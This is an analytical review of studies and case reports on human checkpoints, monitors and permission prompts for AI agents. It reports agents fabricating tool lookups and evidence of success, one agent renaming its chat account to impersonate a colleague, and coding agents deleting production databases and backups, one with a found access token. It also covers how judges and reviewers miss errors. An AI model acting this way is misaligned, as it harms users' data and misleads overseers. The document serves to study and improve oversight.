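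Within each domain, agents that noticed a mistake were hardly more likely to recover from it. Software agents recovered in 76% of cases whether or not they had noticed the mistake. Computer-use agents recovered in 18% of cases when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not. This suggests that a checkpoint may do little if the person only points out that something is wrong. In *UpBench*, too, most failed jobs failed again after an expert had explained the faults. A reviewer has a better chance of helping the agent recover if they can supply the correct step or a test that confirms it.

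In 588 of the failed runs (43%), annotators found no single decisive mistake, and the failure built up gradually. A checkpoint that looks for one bad step would find nothing in these runs. They also raise the study's estimate that about 84% of failed software-repair and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct, because a run with no labelled mistake ends that way by definition. Among failed runs with a labelled mistake, the reported percentages imply that about 78% of computer-use runs and 41% of software-repair runs ended on a step that looked correct.

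There is some evidence that locating errors can improve success rates. The best of six leading models found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. The researchers trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the human labels, then used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the success rate was 90.2% with Scout choosing and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the figures were 78.0% and 75.6%, although another agent scored 76.8% in a single attempt. These gains come from discarding bad runs after they finish. The researchers suggest that a model like Scout could also stop a run at its first mistake, but they did not test this.

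### Controls that might have stopped 95 failures

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It had administrator rights in the company chat and renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, Mike Chen, addressing him as Alex. Over the rest of the run, it reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. The user list showed two people called Alex Turner and the chat window showed Mike Chen's name, but the agent never used either clue.

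For the main study, the researchers took failed runs by teams of AI agents from two public collections. Most came from Who&When, whose tasks are research questions that require web searches and calculations. A separate instance of Claude read the log of each run and filled in a 38-field form, which covered where the error began, how it spread, whether there was evidence against it, whether anything was done in response, and which controls would have reached it.

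The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error and its symptom was 67% of the run's length. Of the errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup that the agent never performed. Who&When also has human labels for the decisive step. The model placed the error's origin within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. It chose an earlier step than the human label in 37 of 88 runs, usually because the plan already contained the false assumption that the agent later acted on.

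In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 88% of those, nobody acted on the contradiction. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four of these responses removed part of the false belief or faulty data that had caused the trouble, and none removed all of it.

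The sample contains only failures. If an agent had noticed the evidence and fully repaired the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. It is therefore unsurprising that no repair worked, and the 88% does not mean that agents ignore contradicting evidence 88% of the time. The coding study, which included successes, found that most successful runs involved a recovery. The 72% does show that a reviewer with the full log would often have had something to find.

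For each run, the annotating model listed every control that would have seen and reached the error, and chose the most direct one:

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge (another AI model) | 70 | 11 |
| Task terms fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
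| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Fixed rules on permitted actions | 30 | 3 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 | 4 |
| Separating outside data from instructions | 4 | 1 |
| Saving and restoring states | 1 | 0 |

A separate field recorded whether restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix it, if someone had detected it. This would have worked in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

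In this table, human review could reach 31 failures and an independent judge could reach 70. Human review was not the most direct control for any failure. Much of the difference follows from the definitions. The researchers assume that a human reviewer sees a packet of proposed effects and evidence and can veto or escalate, whereas a judge may read the agents' outputs and logs. A person with the full log might reach as many errors as the judge, if they had time to read it. The definitions also tie human review to approvals, policies and accountability, and none of the 95 errors began in those areas because the runs involved no people.

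The controls in other rows could also involve a person. In the Alex Turner run, the proposed rule for stalled runs would escalate after a set number of identical waiting messages, possibly to a person. A person could also approve the task terms at the start, making that control a form of plan approval. The zero therefore does not show that human checkpoints are useless.

Even the larger numbers show only which errors were within reach, not how many a reviewer would catch. If people noticed and fixed 39% of the errors within their reach, as programmers did with silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, human review would stop about 12 of the 95 failures. If the judge matched the best result of the monitor in the coding study (28.8%), it would stop about 20. Both rates come from other tasks, so these estimates only illustrate how many reachable errors a review can fail to stop.

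Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of agreement with human annotators and did not re-run any agent with a control in place. Almost none of the runs touched a shared or outside system, so the sample provides little evidence about payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, for which companies most often want human approval.

### Crashes that look like agent errors

Who&When includes 58 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents under an orchestrator. A text search of the raw logs, with no reliance on the annotator, found that 26 of these runs (45%) crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of the 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

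In Who&When, human annotators attributed four of those 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, usually the one browsing the web. That agent may well have made a mistake before the crash. But a method that learns to attribute failures to the browsing agent would score well on these runs without explaining where the final answer came from.

Other researchers avoid the problem by leaving such runs out. Zhao and colleagues dropped 1,197 of 5,040 planned coding runs, almost a quarter, because they ended abnormally or did not finish, mainly through faults in the harness or infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues also excluded infrastructure failures. This makes sense in a study of agents' decisions, but for a company each dropped run would be a job that did not get done.

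Counting crashes as agent errors can make human review look weaker than it is, because a reviewer of the agent's decisions could not have prevented a rejected request. If researchers drop crashes instead, the whole system can look more reliable than it will be in use. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting agent errors separately from runs that the harness ended.

### Testing a judgement by re-running the agent

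A claim that a control "would have" stopped a failure is about a run that never happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers who label a finished log cannot distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the agent to a point partway through the run, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. They had two language models classify 41 failure-analysis papers. One model found one paper that restored a working state and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

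Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, make this kind of test. Their agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. Another AI model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the shop to its exact state before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue, five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is

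causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

The placebo is needed because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Crediting a control with every success after an intervention would therefore overstate its effect.

Thirteen models each diagnosed 62 failures. The best score was 51.3 percentage points, and the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. Some proposed corrections made the results worse. In one run, the agent succeeded in three of five continuations from its original refund of €2.66, but in none of five after the refund was changed to €12.26.

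In a second test, five AI supervisors watched runs in progress without knowing how they would end. They saw each irreversible action before the agent carried it out and could replace one action per run. On runs heading for failure, they raised the success rate by 30.6 to 45.5 points. Hindsight helped GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed the finished failures and 30.6 as a live supervisor. Three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference.

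This suggests that some judgements based on finished logs overstate what the same reviewer could do during the run. It also shows that a well-timed intervention can rescue many failing runs, which the log studies could not establish. But every supervisor was an AI model, and a person might not stay as attentive through the 17 checkpoints in an average run.

A re-run may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored copies of 24 saved states in a test environment with random tool failures. The copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tool failures were rare and in 20 when failures were more frequent. They differed because the saved state didn't include the position in the random number sequence. Researchers therefore need to compare a restored run with the original as well as with other restored copies.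 Canale and Soulis guard against this problem by checking that the re-run reproduces every recorded observation exactly before they change anything.

### Inferences for each form of checkpoint

None of these studies included a human checkpoint, so the implications below are inferences from when and why errors occurred. The studies also measure distances in steps, which don't show how many hours or days an error persists in a running business.

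Plan approval comes early enough to catch errors that begin in the task description or the strategy. In the study of 95 failures, 13 errors entered when the agents received the task, mostly because a managing agent had passed on a garbled version of the task or a different task. A reviewer who compared that description with the original request would have had a good chance of noticing. A plan might also reveal that the agent had ignored a stated requirement, the cause of 14.9% of the coding failures. It is less likely to reveal a false assumption about the environment. A reviewer could have prevented the website failure at this stage only by predicting that a routine command would fail silently.

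The best time for a mid-run review depends on the task. In command-line work, a review at about step 10 would come after more than half of the decisive errors but before most of them had produced a visible sign. The reviewer would have to test the agent's assumptions, for instance by checking which folder it was in, rather than rely on error messages. In software repair, the same review would come before most first mistakes. An organisation could use its own failed runs to see when errors usually enter and schedule reviews accordingly.

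The best point to correct an error can be later than the point where it enters. In GPT-6.1 Sol's diagnoses of failures in the simulated shop, the step to correct was on average 80% of the way through the run. A miscalculated refund, for example, does no harm until the agent pays it, so a check just before payment can still prevent the damage. This supports using permission prompts before irreversible actions, provided the prompt shows the evidence behind the action.

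Choosing which actions should trigger a prompt is harder. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions, most of which overwrote files or deleted data, and judged 75% of them irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. A keyword search would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a product that prompts only for commands that match a list of dangerous patterns would probably miss many of them too.

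By final acceptance, every error that will affect the result has already been made, but the errors may no longer be easy to spot. Many failed runs end on a step that looks correct, and in the coding study about a quarter contained fabricated evidence of success. Reading the agent's closing report is therefore a weak check, and the reviewer needs to test the result itself against the original request, for example by opening the repository to see whether the website is there.

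## Case studies: how long errors go unnoticed and who finds them

Case studies of agents in daily use can show how long an error went unnoticed and who found it. The most detailed record comes from a single system whose owner, an independent researcher, documented its failures for eight weeks in spring 2026. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures that continued while every automatic indicator showed success.

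### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Wu's system is a personal assistant that has run continuously on one Mac since early March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs gather material, maintain a library of more than 1,100 notes, and send Wu digests and analyses through WhatsApp and Discord. Its automatic defences included 4,286 unit tests (each checks one small piece of code) and 827 further checks on rules and settings.

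The study covers failures between 9 April and 2 June that reached the live system, had a silent phase, and ended with a full written investigation. Their causes and durations varied widely:

| Failure | Silent for | What hid it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saved notes under a reserved file name, which made the system blank out its replies | 13 hours | Every component worked as designed |
| A component could not find the list of jobs and ran without it | 5 days | The warning scrolled past unread in a log |
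| A monitoring script crashed on malformed text | 7 days | Nothing monitored the monitor |
| A weekly report contained only leftover headings | Weeks | The status file always recorded success |
| Backups to an external disk failed | 60 days | Diagnostic tools lacked permission to look, and their empty results passed for normal |

Wu concludes that how long a fault went unnoticed depended on how far it lay from any existing check, not on how complex the code was. The faults that went unnoticed longest arose between components that each worked correctly, where no test ran.

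The reported range of 13 hours to 60 days is only approximate. Wu also describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed, and 67 checks that had tested nothing for months. The 60 days include several weeks of diagnosis, in which Wu investigated the backups and ruled out six wrong explanations, so detection took less than 60 days.

### How a malformed character became a "platform crisis"

One of the nightly jobs looks for connections among about 290 notes. A language model first extracts noteworthy developments from the notes, and a second call to a model combines them into an analysis. One night the job went wrong as follows:

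1. A note scraped from the web contained a malformed character. It stopped the program partway through writing a request to the model, so the request was incomplete.
2. The software that passes requests to the model rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job's logging function wrote that message to the channel meant for the model's answers. The next program stored everything on that channel as the night's findings.
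4. The second model call received error messages where it expected findings. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
5. The system sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

No alarm sounded and every test passed. Wu found the failure by reading the digest. Wu added several safeguards, the most important of which was a three-character change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

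Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", because the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable but false text. Four of the 22 failures were of this kind and lasted for hours or days. A permission prompt before the digest was sent would probably not have helped much if it had shown only the digest. To catch the error, a reviewer would have needed to know that there was no such crisis or to see the error messages the analysis was based on.

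### A weekly half-hour review

Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to look at the assistant's output as an ordinary user would, with no coding allowed. Wu considered whether there were too many alerts, how promptly messages arrived, how much useful information they contained, and how good the responses were. Each review covered many runs at once and examined the product, not the agent's log.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a review could find errors. If an error begins at a random time, reviews take place every T days, and each review has an independent chance d of finding it, the average detection time is

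T(1/d − 1/2).

With weekly reviews, an error goes unnoticed for an average of 3.5 days if the reviewer never misses anything. If each review has a 39% chance of catching the error, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, the average is about 14 days.

Wu estimates that a person looking at the output found about 70% of the silent failures, but that share combines the weekly sessions with everyday use. Wu received the assistant's messages every day and would probably have noticed 13 hours of blank replies without a scheduled review. Wu reports that the sessions kept turning up more problems than the automatic checks did, but does not say how many problems the sessions found. The 70% is therefore evidence for having an attentive user, and only indirect evidence for a weekly checkpoint.

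Wu (2026) tried to automate some of this reading in a follow-up study, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*. The program applies five rules, such as looking for error codes inside a digest, and passes anything suspicious to an AI model to judge. In tests, the rules caught all six examples of past failures they were designed for but none of four new kinds. The program raised no alarms in 12 days of live use or in 56 later runs. During that later period, Wu spotted two false labels in a nightly digest, one of which presented a social media source as more credible than it was.

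The follow-up also shows that people find failures other than mistakes in text. Wu classified 24 failures, including the original 22, and 16 of them had produced no text in which a reader could have found the fault. If people found about 15 of the original 22, they must have found at least seven in some other way, such as by noticing that an expected analysis never arrived. An organisation that asks reviewers only to approve finished items would miss such failures, because a job that never ran produces nothing to approve.

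Wu missed some failures too. In September 2026, Wu discovered that two jobs had been failing to save material to the note library for about five months. The program that stored the notes discarded their content, saved a fragment of the command instead, and reported success. It did this 327 times. Wu found the problem by asking an unrelated question and getting a count of zero that should have been positive.

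That failure must have begun around late April, during the first study, but it is not among the 22. If Wu kept to the schedule, about 20 weekly reviews passed without revealing it. An error with a 39% chance of discovery at each review would go unnoticed through 20 independent reviews only about one time in 20,000. So this failure was probably almost impossible to see in the messages Wu was reading, and more frequent reviews of the same kind would not have helped.

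### Old and new kinds of failure

Partway through the first study, Wu examined how the 827 automatic checks and their predecessors had dealt with the first 15 incidents. The checks in place before each incident could not have fully prevented any of the 15, but they could have given partial warning of two. Twelve of the failures involved something no check had ever covered. The new checks Wu added after each incident would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

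The zero is weak evidence of the checks' overall value, since any failure they prevented would never have reached the live system and so would not be in the sample. The 13 of 15 is more informative, because Wu tests new checks by deliberately recreating the fault. However, it measures protection only against failures Wu already understood.

The results suggest dividing the work so that a person finds each new kind of failure and an automatic check then looks for it every day. Repairing a fault did not always prevent it from recurring. Two days after Wu fixed a missing line of code in one script, an automated tool introduced the same omission into eight others.

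The case does not show that the weekly review lowered the error rate. Wu selected only silent failures that someone eventually found and did not count successful runs, so an error rate cannot be calculated. Leaving out failures that tests had caught also makes people look better at finding errors, compared with tests, than they may be. Wu, who wrote the study, also owns, operates and uses the system, and classified the failures with help from Claude but no independent judge. Wu acknowledges that an unusually attentive operator may have raised the 70% figure.

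There was also no comparable period without the review. Incidents became less frequent in the last five weeks, but by then Wu had added many automatic checks and begun removing redundant parts of the system. Wu could estimate the review's catch rate by planting errors, or its effect on detection time by skipping it in randomly chosen weeks.

A wider collection of incidents suggests that silent failures also occur outside Wu's system. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 AI incidents using public sources such as court documents and company reports. In 19 of them (53%), there was no alert, and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the failure. The incidents involve AI systems in general, not only agents, and Bajaj counts at least one category of failure as silent by definition, which raises the share. Errors that a reviewer catches before they cause harm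 rarely become public, so these incidents can't show how often review works.

### The claim that errors fell from 23.4% to 5.1%

Some practitioners publish figures from before and after they added checkpoints. Ijaz's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) for AI Agents* describes agents that sorted support tickets, summarised documents and suggested code changes for a software company. In their first week, the agents closed 34 tickets they should have passed to engineers, including three about ongoing outages. Ijaz reports that after the team introduced human checkpoints, the rate of critical errors fell from 23.4% to 5.1% and the average detection time from 3.2 hours to 18 minutes.

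| Information needed | What Ijaz reports |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | 4.2 million tasks in total, but not the number of high-stakes tasks, to which the error rates apply |
| Definition of an error | "Wrong action, data loss, wrong escalation", without saying who judged this or how |
| Period | Six months before the checkpoints and 14 months in total, though elsewhere the 14 months seem to start with the checkpoints |
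| Other changes | The agents' accuracy without human help rose from 76.6% to 91.2% on high-stakes tasks |

The rise in accuracy from 76.6% to 91.2% matters most. It means the error rate fell from 23.4%, exactly the figure reported before the checkpoints, to 8.8%. If the two sets of figures cover the same tasks, the agents' own improvement would have produced that drop even if no one had reviewed their work. The checkpoints would then account only for the further drop to 5.1%, meaning they stopped about 42% of the remaining errors.

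Ijaz attributes the agents' improvement to training on reviewers' corrections. If that is right, human review also contributed indirectly to the larger drop. But Ijaz doesn't say whether the team also changed the underlying model, its instructions or its tools during those months.

Other figures in the post are hard to reconcile. By the end, the agents handled 18,000 tasks a day, people reviewed 23% of them, and each review took 1.8 minutes. That would require about 124 hours of review every day, yet Ijaz says three reviewers spent about 15 hours a week in total. Ijaz also reports that the new routing caught 89% of errors before execution. If that figure applied to the same tasks, the remaining error rate would have been about 1%, not 5.1%. In a closing note, Ijaz discloses adjusting some numbers to protect proprietary information but doesn't specify which ones.

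The improvement in detection time is also ambiguous. Ijaz gives 18 minutes as both the average detection time and the average wait for review. If the team counted an error as detected when a reviewer rejected the proposed action, the new figure mostly measures how long actions waited for review. It could have fallen to 18 minutes even if the errors that escaped review took as long to discover as before.

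Ijaz's account of the first attempt is more believable, because it describes a simple overload. The team required approval for every action. The agents produced more than 12,000 items a day, but the three reviewers could process only about 200 an hour, or 4,800 a day even if they worked around the clock. Within two days, more than 14,000 items were waiting. After the third day, the reviewers were approving 99.7% of items, which Ijaz took as a sign that they had stopped reading them. This fits Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model.

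At one stage, the team reviewed a random 10% of the agents' actions, then abandoned the method because it caught only 11% of errors, which is about what a 10% sample should catch. Random sampling is a poor way to stop errors but a good way to estimate how common they are. If the team had kept checking random samples of finished work, with the same definition of an error throughout, it could have compared error rates over time and properly measured the effect of its checkpoints.

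### A veto that caught two mistakes in six weeks

Kondratiuk's *I Added a Human Veto to My PM Agent* makes a more modest claim about an agent that collects information from project-tracking software, writes a weekly summary and posts it to a team's chat channel. In three months, the agent had made two embarrassing posts. One listed a problem the team had solved 48 hours earlier, and the other described a finished task as overdue. Kondratiuk then required the agent to send each draft to a private channel and wait for a thumbs-up. In about six weeks, this check stopped two mistakes and led to one improved draft. It took about three minutes a day.

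These numbers are too small to show that fewer errors reached the team. At the earlier rate of two bad posts in three months, six weeks would average about 0.9. If such posts occur independently, there would be a 40% chance of none in that time even without a veto. Kondratiuk does not say whether any mistakes got past the veto, or how many drafts the agent produced.

The two catches are still direct evidence that the checkpoint can work. The agent had finished the drafts and would have posted them if Kondratiuk had approved, so it is clear that the veto stopped them, even without comparing two periods. The main limitation is that this evidence relies on Kondratiuk's own judgement of what counted as a mistake.

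Kondratiuk also reports reading every draft carefully in the first week but approving them without really checking by the third. Requiring at least one typed word instead of an emoji reportedly solved the problem. But that fix had been in place for only a few weeks, and people can get used to typing "ok" just as they get used to clicking a button. Kondratiuk does not say whether the two catches came before or after the fix.

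### A production database deleted while its owner watched

The agents in these accounts mostly produced messages, which people could correct later. In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of an online course platform in about an hour. He published a timeline under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and relies on a state file to record what already exists.

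| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February, about 10 p.m. | Grigorev starts work on a new website without the state file, which is on his old computer |
| Shortly afterwards | He sees Terraform creating a long list of resources that should already exist, and stops it |
| Before 11 p.m. | The agent starts deleting the duplicates while he copies the old files across |
| About 11 p.m. | The agent runs Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes the live system and its automatic backups |
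| 27 February, about 12:30 a.m. | Amazon, the cloud provider, finds a backup that he cannot see |
| About 10 p.m. | The database is back in service |

The agent had unpacked the old files and replaced the current state file with one that described the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would switch to the "destroy" command because that would be cleaner and simpler. This seemed logical to him, so he let it continue. The platform held two and a half years of students' work. Fortune (2026) also traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

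Plan approval would probably not have prevented the error, because a plan to delete the duplicate resources would have been correct and the dangerous state file entered the process only later. The agent had earlier recommended keeping the new website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, which increased the risk.

A permission prompt just before the "destroy" command had the best chance of working, if it listed what the command would delete. Grigorev had spotted the earlier problem from a list of resources, so he might well have noticed his live database in another list. This time he saw only the agent's reason for using the command. The command also ran with an "auto-approve" setting, which skips Terraform's own request for confirmation. His experience fits Hossain and colleagues' results with different approval screens.

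Escalation could have helped if the harness had required the agent to stop when it changed its method of deletion. The agent announced the change but didn't ask a question or wait for an answer. A daily or weekly review would have come too late, since the loss occurred only about an hour after the work started. Grigorev discovered the damage soon afterwards by checking the website, but by then he could only try to recover the data.

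He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and created separate backups, which he tests every day. Because he added these other safeguards too, we won't be able to tell how much the manual review helped if he never loses another database.

Another deletion shows how the design of the surrounding system can give people more time to act. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a rental-management software company, deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. No one could have noticed and stopped the deletion in nine seconds, so a human checkpoint would have had to come before it.

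In the hosting company Railway's own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer and sent the deletion request directly to Railway's programming interface. People who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but requests through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests through the programming interface.

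If deleted data is kept for 48 hours, a later checkpoint can still reverse the deletion, as long as someone looks in time. A person who notices an outage within an hour can restore the data. But if the deletion causes no obvious problem, a weekly review has only a two-in-seven chance of falling within the 48 hours. An organisation that relies on scheduled reviews therefore needs to keep deleted data for longer than the interval between them, and longer still if reviewers may miss the problem the first time.

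## Usage data and surveys: how people oversee agents, and whether overseen agents last

The case studies come from a few people who chose to write about their own agents. Usage logs and surveys cover far more systems and show how people ordinarily oversee them. But these sources are weaker evidence on whether oversight works, because people chose their own checkpoints and often nobody recorded how the work turned out.

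### Agents that reached production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and studied 20 agent systems through interviews between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot. Of these, 68% could run at most ten steps before needing human input, and 47% could run at most four. Human evaluation was the most common way to check quality, at 74%.

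Every question was optional. The question about steps got 60 answers and the one about evaluation only 31, so the 74% represents 23 systems.

The share of systems with a human checkpoint at least every ten steps is probably below 68%. The survey asked how many steps a system could run before it needed input from its user, and that user could be another program. A support assistant that looks up an answer in three steps and then waits for the next question would also count toward the 68%, even though nobody has checked its work.

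Respondents ticked every evaluation method that gave them confidence in their system's output. The human methods included expert review and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, often before launch. About half of the respondents also ticked evaluation by another AI model. The answers show that most of these teams use human evaluation, but they don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the teams rely mainly on it.

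The interviews give more detail about the checkpoints. At one company, an agent diagnoses faults in live computer systems and recommends a repair, which engineers carry out themselves. Two other teams have an AI model score the agent's answers, then send experts the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. That sample lets the teams estimate how many errors the AI model misses, which Ijaz's team could not do.

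Human review was one of several restraints on these agents. Developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance in 16 of the 20 cases, and six teams gave their agents read-only access. If these systems proved reliable, the reason may be their narrow tasks rather than human review.

Pan and colleagues recruited interviewees through their professional contacts, starting with large technology companies. They publicised the survey at agent conferences, in an online course and on social media. Respondents who worked on several systems could pick the one closest to full production. They could also describe a system as "retired or sunset", but the main analysis excluded those systems.

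The sample thus consists of survivors, and it cannot show what helped them survive. Frequent human input may be common among surviving agents because it keeps agents in use, or because it was common from the start. The relationship is

odds among survivors = odds at launch × (survival rate with frequent input ÷ survival rate without it).

With 68% of the survivors in the frequent-input group, their odds are 68 to 32, or about 2.1. The effect on survival then depends on a number that nobody collected:

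| Share with frequent input at launch | Survival with frequent input, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 times as high |
| 68% | The same |
| 80% | About half as high |

When Pan and colleagues included prototypes, research systems and retired systems, the typical step limit was looser, which they take as a sign that teams deliberately restrict agents for production. That is plausible, and several interviewees said so. But many research systems were never meant for production, so they are a poor guide to what the surviving agents looked like at launch.

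### How people use checkpoints in Claude Code

Logs record what people did at a checkpoint without relying on their own accounts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate for commands doesn't show that reviewers were inattentive. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The evidence for inattention comes from the experiment in which most of the 1,053 testers approved a planted dangerous command. The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how many contained errors either. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have remembered a requirement, and people in *Plan-Then-Execute* often made correct plans worse. The difference between the two rates does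 suggest that people see plans as open to discussion but approve commands mainly to keep the task moving.

The two percentages also use different units, since one is a share of prompts and the other a share of plans. At these rates, someone who sees 50 prompts and one plan in a session will refuse an average of 1.5 prompts and 0.39 plans. Permission prompts could therefore produce more refusals overall, but they require many more decisions.

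Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users gave agents full automatic approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

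Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble and interrupt when they see it. These interruptions aren't checkpoints, because they aren't planned in advance and happen only if the user is paying attention. They often aren't corrections either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those proportions hold for experienced users, they correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns.

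The comparison also mixes different people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to automate from the start, and they may also attempt harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It mostly stopped to ask for preferences and information. In 35% of stops it offered a choice of approaches, in 13% it clarified a vague request, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Frequent questions are therefore weak evidence that the agent recognises its own mistakes.

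Because Claude Code is a single product used mostly for programming, Anthropic also sampled almost a million tool calls made through its API, which customers use to build their own agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. The true share is probably lower, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where an early error can affect more of the later work.

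Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. A permission prompt limited to those would interrupt about one call in 125, which a reviewer could plausibly keep up with. But irreversible calls are hard to identify. Rahman and colleagues found that a keyword search missed most of the unsafe actions in their logs.

Some users already ration their attention in this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Anthropic's automatic classifier. An engineer at the software company Gusto still checks every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a health technology company, a manager set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers to promote the feature, so their examples don't show how common the practice is. Vorwerck also reports that the agent now works nine times longer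 between interruptions than under the previous default. This saves time, but errors the classifier misses can also go unnoticed for longer.

### Harm in sessions that were already under suspicion

Anthropic compared manual and automatic approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged all of these sessions, and they came from accounts that allow the company to analyse their data. A model graded each session on two ten-point scales, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic counted 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions where a classifier handled approval as seriously harmful, and all of these reached that level without an explicit request.

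To turn these into rates for ordinary use, one would have to know how many sessions the pipeline flagged. The rate among all sessions is

(share flagged × harm rate among flagged sessions) + (share not flagged × harm rate among the others).

Anthropic gives only the harm rate among flagged sessions. The table uses invented numbers of flagged sessions and assumes that the rest contained no serious harm:

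| | Manual approval | Classifier, equal flagging | Classifier, more flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 24 | 72 |
| Harm rate among all sessions | 0.063% | 0.024% | 0.072% |

If the pipeline flagged sessions under the classifier more than about 2.6 times as often, the classifier would have the higher overall rate. Longer sessions contain more actions that could trigger a flag, so flagging could well be unequal.

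People also choose their own mode. If others, like the engineer at Gusto, return to manual approval for their riskiest work, the manual group will contain more dangerous sessions no matter how well people review them. And because so many users have rules that suppress prompts, some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may never have been shown to the user for approval. The 6.3% therefore doesn't measure how much harm reviewers let through.

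The gap held at every level of severity, and the experiment with testers found a gap in the same direction. Together, the two results make it likely that the classifier stops more dangerous actions than routine clicking on permission prompts does. They don't show whether the prompts are better than nothing, because neither study had a group without any checks.

### Interventions in successful tasks

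*Research acceleration*, OpenAI's (2026) report on its own researchers' work, states that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran. A classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the analysis excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome.

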